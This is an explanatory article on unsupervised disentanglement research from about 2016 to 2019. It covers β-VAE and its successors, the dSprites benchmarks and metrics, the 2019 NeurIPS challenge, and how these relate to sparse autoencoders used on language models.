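# The decline of disentanglement research after 2019 and its lessons for sparse autoencoders

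## What disentanglement research tried to do

Disentanglement research is a branch of machine learning that tries to train a neural network, usually on images, so that each of the network's internal variables tracks one property of the data, such as an object's size or position. The version that drew the most attention, from about 2016 to 2019, required the network to learn this from images without labels for the properties. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) cast doubt on that version. Several leading researchers then moved to causal representation learning, which looks for hidden variables and the causal relations among them, or to object-centric learning, which represents each object in a scene separately. Since 2023 a different community has trained sparse autoencoders, which are closely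 related to the earlier methods, to find meaningful variables inside language models. How far the earlier field declined and whether its troubles carry over to sparse autoencoders are both open to dispute, and the answers depend on what the earlier researchers were trying to do.

### Factors of variation

A program draws a large set of black-and-white images, each 64 pixels on a side and showing one white arrow. For each image, it sets the arrow's size, horizontal position, vertical position and angle. These are factors of variation, properties that differ between data points and help to generate them. Each image is stored as 4,096 pixel values, none of which corresponds to a factor. Moving the arrow slightly to the right changes pixels all along its outline, and enlarging it changes many of the same pixels.

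A disentangled representation of an image is a short list of numbers, each of which depends on only one factor, such as the size or horizontal position of an arrow. If the arrow grows, only one number changes. An entangled representation can hold the same information in mixed form. Suppose its first number is the size plus the horizontal position, and its second is the size minus the horizontal position. Anyone who knows these formulas can recover both factors (half the sum of the two numbers is the size), but a growing arrow now changes both numbers, and neither measures a property with an ordinary name.

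Locatello and colleagues described this picture as a two-step process. First, a vector of factors $z$ is drawn from a distribution $P(z)$, and then the observation $x$, here the image, is drawn from $P(x|z)$. The learner sees only $x$ and has to find a function $r(x)$, the representation. The usual intuition is that $r(x)$ is disentangled if a change in one factor $z_i$ changes one entry of $r(x)$. They add that the field had no single accepted formal definition. One is hard to write even for the arrow, because an angle of 359 degrees is next to an angle of zero, so no single number can track a full turn without a jump. Some factors seem to need a small group of numbers, and a definition has to allow for such groups.

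### The case for disentangling

The standard argument for wanting such representations predates the methods that made the field active. In *Representation Learning*, a review published in a journal the following year, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) proposed that the success of a learning algorithm depends so heavily on how its data are represented because some representations hide the explanatory factors and others expose them. Their example was a photograph, in which light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces all interact. One object's shadow can fall across another and look like an edge. An algorithm that works from pixels has to handle all of these interactions at once.

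Bengio and colleagues concluded that the safest policy is to "disentangle as many factors as possible" and discard as little information as is practical. The alternative was to build features that ignore irrelevant factors, such as lighting in face recognition. They objected that this throws information away, and that designers often cannot know beforehand which information a later task will need. The same features may also have to serve several tasks, each with its own relevant factors.

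One benefit they expected was needing less data. They argued that once a network has separated the high-level concepts, the relations among those concepts should be much simpler, so a learner should need far fewer examples to model them. For example, if someone wants to sort large arrows from small ones with only twenty labeled images, a learner using the disentangled representation only has to find a threshold on one number. A learner that starts from pixels has to discover from the same twenty images that position and angle are irrelevant. Sorting arrows is a downstream task, which means a task that uses a learned representation but is not the task the representation was trained on.

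The comparison with pixels somewhat overstates the benefit of disentanglement. A simple classifier on the sum-and-difference representation would also do well with twenty labels, since it needs to find only two weights where the disentangled version needs one. Most of the reduction in labels in this example comes from replacing 4,096 pixels with four informative numbers, and would remain even if those numbers were quite entangled. Separating the factors might still help with more complicated mixtures or harder tasks, but that needed testing.

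The second expected benefit was transfer, which means using what a system learned on one task to help with another. Bengio and colleagues supposed that many tasks depend on overlapping subsets of the same underlying factors, so a representation that captures those factors would be useful for all of them. They cited two transfer-learning competitions that representation-learning algorithms won in 2011. Those wins are good evidence for learned representations in general but weaker evidence for disentangled ones, because shared factors were only a proposed explanation of the success.

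But the review also notes that researchers had begun to train deep networks on large labelled datasets without an unsupervised stage beforehand, and reported that adding one brought little or no improvement. Bengio and colleagues took this as a sign that unsupervised learning acts as a kind of prior knowledge, which a system needs less when labels are plentiful.

By 2019 researchers hoped for more from disentanglement. In the literature that Locatello and colleagues summarised, disentangled representations were supposed to have a compact, interpretable structure, so that a person could look at a latent and say what it stood for. They were also supposed to help with few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples), let users remove nuisance factors, and help answer questions about what would have happened had one factor been different. Researchers also hoped they would improve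 fairness. If one variable holds a person's sex and the others do not depend on it, a bank that scores loan applications can drop that variable, as it would a nuisance factor, and keep the rest.

The 2012 review described it as an open question how to turn "disentangle the factors" into a training objective that a computer can optimise, and whether anything is needed beyond fitting the data well with a good model. Instead of proposing an objective, it gave ten general assumptions about the world that a learner might build in. One is that neighbouring frames of a video mostly share the same values of the relevant factors. Another is that only a few of the possible factors matter for any single observation.

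Assumptions of this sort are inductive biases. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well, including the network's design and the details of training. Disentangling requires inductive biases because the images alone give no reason to prefer the code with separate sizes and positions over the sum-and-difference code, which describes the arrows exactly as well. Locatello and colleagues later proved a general theorem to this effect.

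### From the autoencoder to the variational autoencoder

Nearly all the methods of the period after 2016 start from the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It has two halves. An encoder $f$ turns the input $x$ into a list of internal variables, the latents, and a decoder $g$ turns the latents back into a reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts both halves to make the total reconstruction error small,

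$$\sum_t L\big(x^{(t)},\, g(f(x^{(t)}))\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far a reconstruction is from the original and the sum runs over the training examples. No labels enter anywhere. Something has to stop the network from simply copying its input, and the classical way is to allow fewer latents than there are input values, so that the encoder must compress.

Compression alone does not determine what each latent means. If the encoder and decoder are linear and the error is squared distance, the autoencoder learns the same subspace as principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. But as Bengio and colleagues note, it need not learn the same axes within that subspace. Any invertible linear mixture of the latents reconstructs the data equally well if the decoder undoes the mixing.

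Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave the autoencoder a probabilistic form, the variational autoencoder or VAE. They assumed the same two-step process, in which hidden variables $z$ are drawn from some distribution and the data $x$ are generated from $z$. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution of the hidden variables before any image is seen. In their main example it is a standard Gaussian, so every latent has mean zero and variance one and is independent of the others. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every latent. These define a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latent values that might have produced the image. The network samples from this distribution by computing $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and passes the sample to the decoder, which assigns a probability $p(x|z)$ to the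 image. Because the randomness is in $\epsilon$, the training algorithm can still compute how a small change to $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change the result.

Training then maximises, for each image,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, given latents sampled from the encoder, and it is high when those latents contain enough information to rebuild the image. The second term subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image is from the prior and is zero only when the two match. Kingma and Welling derived the whole expression as a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model, so increasing it also tends to improve the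 model's fit to the data.

With Gaussians, the penalty for one latent is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$. If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for some latent whatever the image, the penalty is zero and the latent contains no information about the image. If for one particular arrow the encoder outputs $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a narrow distribution centered far from zero, the penalty is about 3.8. The objective therefore penalizes all information that a latent carries, and the network does best to encode information only where it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

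Kingma and Welling built the VAE for efficient inference in probabilistic models, and listed denoising and visualisation among its uses. Two features made it appealing for disentangling. The latents are independent of each other under its prior, which matches the assumption of Bengio and colleagues that factors tend to change independently. Its decoder is also a full neural network, which met an objection in their review that adding features together is too crude a way to compose an image, since no sum of a grey pattern and a generic colour yields a coloured pattern. Most later methods kept this architecture and changed the objective, beginning with β-VAE, which put an adjustable weight on the penalty term.

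### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders mainly to study networks that are already trained. Each layer of such a network turns the input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers would like to interpret. Often they cannot do this one neuron at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible cause in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. They trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon, since features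 that are rarely active together rarely interfere.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, the encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes latents $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where $M$ is a learned matrix, $b$ a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions $f_i$, the rows of $M$:

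$$\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1.$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Here the dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers. At twice the width, an activation of 512 numbers gets 1,024 latents, of which only a few should be active at a time. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent that responded mostly to apostrophes. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

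The language model stays frozen, as in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), so the autoencoder decomposes the activations of a finished network, whereas a VAE of the disentanglement period decomposed images. This is a difference in how the autoencoders are used, since researchers trained earlier sparse autoencoders directly on images, including MNIST's handwritten digits, and obtained latents that responded to edges, according to *Position* (2025).

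### Why people compare the two

Disentanglement researchers and users of sparse autoencoders both train an autoencoder on unlabelled data and hope that its latents will match meaningful variables. Elhage and colleagues noted close connections between their ideas and disentanglement. The two groups also share vocabulary, as when Shu and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as disentangling features that superposition has mixed. Bengio and colleagues included the preference for few active latents in their 2012 list of assumptions and traced it to work on sparse coding from 1996.

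Any comparison between disentanglement VAEs and sparse autoencoders has to account for their different assumptions. A VAE for disentanglement typically has few latents (Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten) and a decoder that can combine them in complicated ways. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of latents or more, and its decoder only adds their contributions together. This design makes sense if networks store features as directions, a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues defended while granting that it is not trivial.

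The two groups also differ in whether they know the right answer. Someone who generates images of arrows knows the four factors and can check the latents against them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and researchers haven't agreed on what would belong on one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and used the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

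## β-VAE and the methods that followed it, 2016 to 2018

The first in this run of unsupervised methods, *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, June 2016), built on a generative adversarial network rather than an autoencoder. In such a network, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell those images from real ones. This training does not make any single random number stand for anything, so *InfoGAN* set a few of the numbers apart as a code and rewarded the generator for high mutual information between the code and the image. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, so the reward is high when the code can be worked out from the image.

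For handwritten digits, InfoGAN used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. It trained without labels, but the ten values lined up with the ten digits closely enough to classify them with a 5 per cent error rate once someone had matched each value to a digit. The continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width. On rendered faces, InfoGAN learned codes for lighting and for the horizontal and vertical viewing angles. An earlier method, DC-IGN, had learned these only with supervision.

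The result on digits came partly from the researchers' knowledge that there are ten digits, which they built into the code. The reward also doesn't explain why each code came to control one property. If a generator reversibly scrambles the code before drawing the image, an observer can still recover the code, so the mutual information is just as high. The separation must have come from other choices, such as the form of the codes and the design of the networks.

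### One extra number

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, returned to the variational autoencoder and changed one thing. They multiplied the penalty term by an adjustable number β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues derived the formula by seeking the best reconstruction subject to a limit on the divergence from the prior, with β as the weight of the penalty for exceeding the limit. They hypothesized that a larger β would separate the factors, and tested this by experiment. They had two reasons to expect it. First, a larger β limits how much information the latents can carry, which should force the network to find an efficient code, and if independent factors generated the data, an efficient code might well match those factors. Second,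 the prior treats the latents as independent, so penalizing divergence from it more heavily should make them more independent.

Higgins et al. generated 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares at different positions, scales and angles, a dataset later known as dSprites. They also devised a disentanglement score, based on how accurately a simple classifier can use the latents to identify which factor is the same within each pair in a set of image pairs. With β = 4, β-VAE scored 99.2 per cent, against 61.6 for the ordinary VAE and 73.5 for InfoGAN. DC-IGN, which used supervision, scored 99.3.

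Two details weaken this comparison. Principal components analysis, a linear method that nobody in the field regarded as a solution, scored 84.9 per cent, higher than both InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE. The team also trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds (numbers that set the random elements of a training run), scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores. They did this to exclude runs that had diverged, but it also hides how often a normal run gives a poor result, and a user without labels could not tell which kind of run they had.

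The main evidence for the β-VAE on celebrity photographs and rendered chairs was the latent traversal. The researcher encodes an image, changes one latent in small steps while holding the others fixed, and looks at the decoded images. In the β-VAE trained on chairs, one latent rotated the chair, another changed its width and a third changed its leg style, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. β ranged from 5 for the chairs to 250 for the celebrities. Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing it with a few labels or, where there were none, by inspecting the traversals. In the second case, training needs no labels, but someone who can already recognise a good factor has to choose the model.

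### When a latent is worth keeping

For each latent, β multiplies the Gaussian penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. Suppose a latent records the size of an arrow, and for a particular arrow the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Before multiplication by β, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If knowing the size this precisely raises the log-probability of the reconstruction by 2 nats, the latent is worth keeping at β = 1, because the gain exceeds the penalty. At β = 4 the penalty rises to 3.27 nats, and the network does better to switch the latent off by outputting μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image.

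The network can also encode the size less precisely. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8 the divergence falls to 0.17 nats, so even at β = 4 the penalty is only 0.67, and the network keeps the latent if a rough estimate of the size improves the reconstruction by more than that. Raising β therefore makes some latents less precise and shuts others off, starting with those that contribute least to the pixels. This accounts for the blurry reconstructions that Higgins and colleagues reported. They also found that disentanglement rose and then fell as β increased. When too little capacity remains for all the factors, the latents still in use have to combine them.

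Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, measured the order in which a model encodes factors as its capacity increases. They gave a simplified model the true factors of the dSprites images and optimized how precisely it transmitted each one under a limit on total information. Below 5 nats, it transmitted only horizontal and vertical position. It added scale at about 6 nats, then shape and rotation at higher limits. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels from its proper place makes nearly every pixel along its outline wrong.

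Burgess and colleagues said it was unknown why β-VAE puts two factors into two separate latents, and they proposed an explanation. The encoder adds noise to each latent independently, so it can set a precision for each latent but not for a mixture of latents. Suppose that a good reconstruction needs position to within 0.1 and size only to within 0.5. In the simplest Gaussian case, the average KL term for a latent is −ln σ, so two separate latents give a total of 2.30 + 0.69, or 3.00 nats. A code that stores the sum and difference of the two factors spreads the noise in each latent evenly over both factors. To get position to within 0.1, it has to keep both latents at 0.1, which gives a total of 4.61 nats. The total is lower with separate latents, and β multiplies the difference.

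The argument fails when two factors need the same precision, because then both codes incur the same penalty. Horizontal and vertical position are such a pair, and they always received equal capacity in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues. Yet Higgins and colleagues found that β-VAE very often gave each coordinate its own latent, though they acknowledged that this was not guaranteed. Something else must separate the two, perhaps the square range of positions in the dataset or the network's architecture.

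Burgess and colleagues turned their account into a new training method, which has the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \gamma\,\big|D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\big|.$$

Burgess and colleagues used a large γ (1,000) to keep the divergence close to the target C. On dSprites, they raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. They expected the network to settle on a latent for the most valuable factor before it had capacity for the next, and to end with enough capacity for sharp images. They showed clean traversals on a coloured version of dSprites and on chairs, though they admitted that the right factors for chairs were unclear. The method's name, AnnealedVAE, comes from *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

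### Splitting the penalty into parts

Other researchers suspected that β-VAE was penalising the wrong quantity. The divergence in its objective, averaged over the dataset, is a sum of three terms. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wrote it as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big),$$

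where $q(z)$ is the distribution obtained by pooling the codes of all the images. The proof takes one line: add and subtract $\log q(z)$ and $\log \prod_j q(z_j)$ inside the average, then group the terms.

The first term is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much the latents reveal about which image went in. The second is the total correlation, which measures how far the latents are from being independent of one another across the dataset. The third compares the distribution of each latent, taken alone, with its prior. As an example of total correlation, suppose two latents each take the value 0 or 1 equally often. Their total correlation is zero if they vary independently and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if they always agree, in which case the second latent adds no information to the first. Each latent's own distribution is the same in both cases. Unlike ordinary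 correlation, total correlation detects every kind of dependence, including nonlinear relationships, and it covers all the latents together instead of two at a time.

β-VAE raises the price of all three terms. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that this explains its poor reconstructions, since penalising mutual information removes the very content that the decoder needs. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an extra γ times the total correlation. That quantity is hard to compute directly because it depends on the codes of the whole dataset. Kim and Mnih estimated it by taking a batch of codes and shuffling each latent separately among the images, which destroys any dependence between latents. They then trained a discriminator to tell the real codes from the shuffled ones. If it succeeds, the latents still depend on one another,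 and its level of confidence gives an estimate of how much.

In the same month, Chen, Li and colleagues published the same idea under the name β-TCVAE. Their objective gives the total correlation a weight of β and the other two terms a weight of one, which is FactorVAE's objective with β = 1 + γ. They estimated the total correlation from each training batch with a weighted formula, so they did not need FactorVAE's second network.

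The two teams' results are hard to reconcile. Kim and Mnih reported that FactorVAE disentangled better than β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. Chen, Li and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites when they used fully connected layers instead of convolutional ones, so the ranking depended on a design choice that neither theory covers. They also tried removing the penalty on mutual information entirely. If that penalty were what held β-VAE back, one might expect a further gain, but they found no significant difference. β-TCVAE had the highest median score in their comparison, but they noted that half of its runs could still perform poorly.

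Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, had proposed a simpler method a few months earlier. They wanted the pooled codes to match the independent prior, but judged the divergence between the two too difficult to optimise, so they matched only the covariances. Their method, DIP-VAE, computes the covariance matrix of the latents over a batch and penalises every entry that differs from the identity matrix. This pushes each latent towards a variance of one and no correlation with the others. One version applies the penalty to the encoder's means and a second applies it to the sampled codes. The penalty takes little computation and needs no extra network, but it can miss dependence between latents. If one latent is symmetric around zero and a second is a function of its square, their covariance is zero even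 though the first determines the second.

### A new penalty and a new score

Each of these papers added a term to the VAE objective, reported an improvement over β-VAE and showed rows of latent traversals. Higgins and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, Kim and Mnih, and Chen, Li and colleagues also each introduced a new disentanglement metric alongside their method and used it to show the improvement. Existing metrics had real faults, but introducing new ones this way left the field without a fixed standard for measuring progress. Locatello and colleagues later found that the choice among these methods mattered little.

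Kim and Mnih thought traversals were useful for spotting a failure but unsuitable for comparing methods. A fair comparison would require someone to look at many traversals, from several starting images and random seeds and at different points in training, but a paper has room for only a few. New objectives still appeared after 2018. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026), for example, proposes one that includes β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases.

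Interest was broad by the end of 2017. InfoGAN came from Berkeley and OpenAI, β-VAE and FactorVAE from DeepMind, DIP-VAE from IBM and β-TCVAE from Toronto. On 9 December that year, NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main machine-learning conference, hosted a full-day workshop on disentanglement in Long Beach. NIPS's *Learning Disentangled Representations* (2017) lists twenty accepted papers and eight invited speakers, including Yoshua Bengio, Irina Higgins and the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. Early versions of AnnealedVAE, DIP-VAE and FactorVAE had short talks, and other papers dealt with video, robotic grasping and the sentiment of text. The workshop shows that researchers well outside image modelling thought the idea might be useful to them, though a single workshop can't show how large the field was.

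### Doubts about the target

The organisers of that workshop also complained that research on disentangling "often lacks a clear definition", and asked whether disentangled simply meant statistically independent. The people who built the methods were no more certain. Chen, Li and colleagues called the definition open to debate. Kim and Mnih called their own definition simplistic because it does not allow for correlated or hierarchical factors, and thought it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic data. *Bayes-Factor-VAE* (2019) still reported "several different, sometimes opposing, views", of which independence was the most widely accepted.

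Independence was convenient because a computer can estimate it without labels. But Higgins and colleagues had warned in 2017 that independent latents need not be disentangled. The components found by principal components analysis, for example, are uncorrelated but generally don't match any factor. Kim and Mnih pointed out that if the encoder ignores the image and always outputs the prior, the total correlation is zero but the code is useless. They concluded that low total correlation is necessary for disentangling but not sufficient.

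The claim that disentanglement requires independent latents depends on Chen, Li and colleagues' assumption that the factors themselves vary independently. In a set of photographs where large animals mostly stand outdoors and small ones indoors, a code that recorded size and setting perfectly would have correlated latents, and the penalty would discourage it. Chen, Li and colleagues tested a mild case, using faces whose two viewing angles were dependent. They still obtained disentangled models, and β-TCVAE still did better than β-VAE, but each run was less likely to succeed.

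One response was to replace independence with a definition based on symmetry. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts with the transformations that can act on a scene, such as moving an object sideways or changing its colour. A set of reversible transformations that combine with one another is called a group, and some groups split into subgroups that act without interfering with each other. A representation is disentangled if it splits into matching parts, so that each subgroup changes only its own part. A part can have several dimensions, so the definition also covers the arrow's angle.

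The definition also does not count the three angles of an object that rotates freely in space as three separate factors, though a user of β-VAE might expect it to. This is because turning the object about one axis and then another gives a different result if the order changes. A more serious problem for the methods of the time is that the definition depends on a chosen way of splitting the group. Unordered still images do not show how one scene changes into another, so a learner has little basis for choosing a split.

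Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, argued instead that independence was the wrong goal. They pointed out that β-VAE's usual prior is a round Gaussian, which any rotation leaves unchanged. Rotating the codes therefore doesn't affect how well they fit the prior, even if every latent now mixes several factors. The saving of 1.61 nats in the example of position and size comes entirely from requiring the encoder's noise to be independent in each latent. An encoder free to use correlated noise could rotate its code without worsening the objective.

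"Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" (Mathieu et al., 2018) proposed two requirements in place of independence. The codes of different images should overlap by a suitable amount, which β controls, and the codes of all images taken together should have the structure the user believes the data to have, which is expressed through the prior. Independence is then one possible structure. The paper tested priors that favour clusters and one that favours sparsity, in which most latents stay close to zero for any given image.

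## The benchmarks: dSprites, its successors and the 2019 competition

Researchers who disagreed about the definition of disentanglement still tested their methods on the same few datasets. The best known is dSprites, which the β-VAE team built for its own experiments and released in 2017. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) described it as a unit test, a programmer's term for a small check that one component works as intended.

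### What dSprites assumes

Every dSprites image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. A program drew every combination once, without noise, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Matthey and colleagues also list colour as a factor, but it has only one value.

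The design of dSprites favours the methods that researchers tested on it. Every combination of factor values appears once, so knowing an object's shape gives no information about its position, and the factors have a total correlation of zero. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation among the latents, so on dSprites they push the latents towards a property that the true factors have.

Complete coverage also makes the task easier. Every combination of factors appears in the training data, and researchers usually score a model on the images it was trained on, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Complete coverage is feasible only with few factors, since ten factors with ten values each would need ten billion images. The images also have no clutter, occlusion or shadows, and any difference between two of them comes from a listed factor.

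The ground-truth labels made dSprites useful, but they don't match the images perfectly. Matthey and colleagues chose the values so that no two images are identical, yet a square looks almost the same after a turn of about ninety degrees, as does an ellipse after half a turn. A model can therefore score lower on rotation because it treats nearly identical images as the same.

Later datasets looked more realistic but kept most of this structure. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually known as Shapes3D, shows a single rendered object in a simple room and varies the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. It again has every combination once, for a total of 480,000 images. Cars3D contains renderings of 183 car models from 24 directions and 4 heights. Only three factors vary, and one of them, the car model, lumps together all the visual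 differences between cars. SmallNORB contains real greyscale photographs of fifty toys from five categories under different lighting and from different angles, but the toys stand alone against a plain background.

### How the metrics work

A disentanglement metric compares a model's latents with the known factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* sorts the common metrics into those that intervene on a factor and those that start from a table relating every latent to every factor.

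The BetaVAE score, introduced in the β-VAE paper, uses intervention by holding one factor fixed within each pair of images. A classifier then predicts the shared factor from the average difference in each latent within the pairs, which should be close to zero for a latent that tracks that factor. Kim and Mnih pointed out that the classifier can reach 100 per cent accuracy even when the model has separated all the factors but one, because it can identify the remaining factor by elimination.

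To compute the FactorVAE score, Kim and Mnih fixed one factor across a batch of images and found the latent that varied least relative to its usual spread. The score is how accurately the identity of that latent predicts the fixed factor. The interventional robustness score (IRS), from Suter and colleagues, also intervenes on factors, but it measures how far a latent moves when factors it should ignore are changed.

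The β-TCVAE paper introduced the Mutual Information Gap, or MIG, which is calculated from the mutual information between each latent and each factor. The score for a factor is the difference between the highest and second-highest amounts of information that any latent carries about it, divided by the factor's entropy, which is the most that any latent could carry. The size of a dSprites shape has six equally likely values, so its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If the best latent carries 1.2 nats about size and the next best carries 0.3, the score for size is (1.2 − 0.3)/1.79, or about 0.50. The model's MIG is the average over all factors.

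If the second latent also carried 1.2 nats, the score for size would be zero, because two latents would be sharing one factor. MIG is sometimes too harsh, since the natural way to store an angle without a jump is as a sine and a cosine, which carry equal information about the angle and so score zero. MIG can also be too lenient. If one latent stored size in its tens digit and shape in its units digit, it would carry full information about both, and if no other latent carried any, both factors would get a perfect score.

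SAP, which Kumar and colleagues introduced with DIP-VAE, has the same structure as MIG but replaces mutual information with how well a simple predictor can predict the factor from a single latent. Modularity, from Ridgeway and Mozer, is instead computed from the table latent by latent. It is highest when each latent carries information about only one factor, so the latent with two digits would lower it.

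DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), from Eastwood and Williams, also scores each latent separately, but its table comes from training a predictor for each factor and recording how much the predictor relies on each latent. Comparisons usually report the disentanglement score. If 90 per cent of a latent's importance is for size and 10 per cent is for shape, the entropy of that split is 0.33 nats, against a maximum of ln 5, or 1.61, for five factors. The latent therefore scores 1 − 0.33/1.61, or about 0.80. The model's score is the average over its latents, weighted by their importance.

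All of these metrics need labels, which the methods are supposed to do without. Selecting images that share a size requires knowing the size in every image, and calculating how much information a latent carries about a factor requires a record of the factor's values. A method that passes a test on labelled data might then be trusted on unlabelled data. But researchers also used these scores to choose between settings and training runs, which a user without labels cannot do. *Disentangling Factors of Variations Using Few Labels* points out that anyone who has labels for choosing a model could also use them to train it.

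In *Disentangling disentanglement*, Prabhu looked through a dozen disentanglement papers from NeurIPS 2019 and still saw no consensus on which metric to use.

### The 2019 competition

The 2019 competition was meant to find out how well the leading methods worked on real images, which was still unknown according to its AIcrowd page, *NeurIPS 2019 : Disentanglement Challenge*. The organisers came from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, ETH Zürich, Mila in Montreal and Google Brain. They included Locatello, three of his co-authors on the critical 2019 paper, and Bengio, whose 2012 review had made the case for disentangling.

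The competition used MPI3D, a dataset that Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) built around a robot arm holding one object in front of a camera. It has seven factors: the object's colour (4 values), shape (4) and size (2), the camera's height (3), the background colour (3) and the angles of two of the arm's joints (40 each). The combinations of these values give 460,800 images. MPI3D comes in three versions: simple computer renderings, realistic renderings and photographs of the physical arm. Researchers could therefore change how real the images looked while keeping the factors the same.

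Entrants submitted a training program rather than a trained model. The server ran it on unlabelled images in random order, then scored the latents against labels that only the organisers held. Stage 1 ran from 28 June to 6 August 2019. Entrants developed their methods on the simple renderings, the public leaderboard showed their scores on the realistic ones, and the final ranking used hidden photographs. Stage 2 ran from 2 September to 1 October. The organisers originally planned to use realistic renderings for the public leaderboard again, but AIcrowd's *Announcement start of round 2* put photographs on both leaderboards. The final ranking used objects that entrants had not seen.

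The organisers ranked the entries on each of five metrics (FactorVAE, DCI, SAP, IRS and MIG), and the entry with the lowest sum of ranks won. Each team also had to write a three-page report, and 9,000 of the 20,000 euros in prize money was for the best reports. The organisers reserved the right to disqualify any method that would by design fail on a slightly different problem, such as one with another mechanism for moving the objects.

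The stated goal was to find the factors "in an unsupervised fashion". But after some participants asked about transfer learning, the organisers announced in *Regarding Transfer Learning!*, on AIcrowd's forum, that entrants could start from networks trained on any data, which shaped the results.

### The leading entries

*NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge* (Seitzer, 2020) reports that a standard β-VAE with a new kind of input took second place in stage 1. Seitzer passed each image through VGG19, a network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A late layer of VGG19 produces 512 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, and Seitzer reduced each grid to one number by combining maxima over regions of several sizes. The β-VAE learned to reconstruct these 512 numbers instead of the pixels, using 18 latents. On the hidden photographs, the method came first of 35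 on FactorVAE, with a score of 0.792, and second on DCI and SAP, but only 21st on IRS.

For stage 2, Seitzer, Foltyn and Kemeth (2020), in a second report of the same title, used labels directly. They trained VGG19 further to predict all seven factors in the two simulated datasets, with accuracy of about 98 per cent for the joint angles and 99.9 per cent for the rest. They then discarded the predictors and trained a β-VAE on the network's features for the photographs. Their FactorVAE score was 0.992 on photographs of the original objects and 0.893 on the unseen objects. The second score was still the best by a wide margin, but they finished second again. They acknowledged that needing labels from a matching simulation limits where the method can be used.

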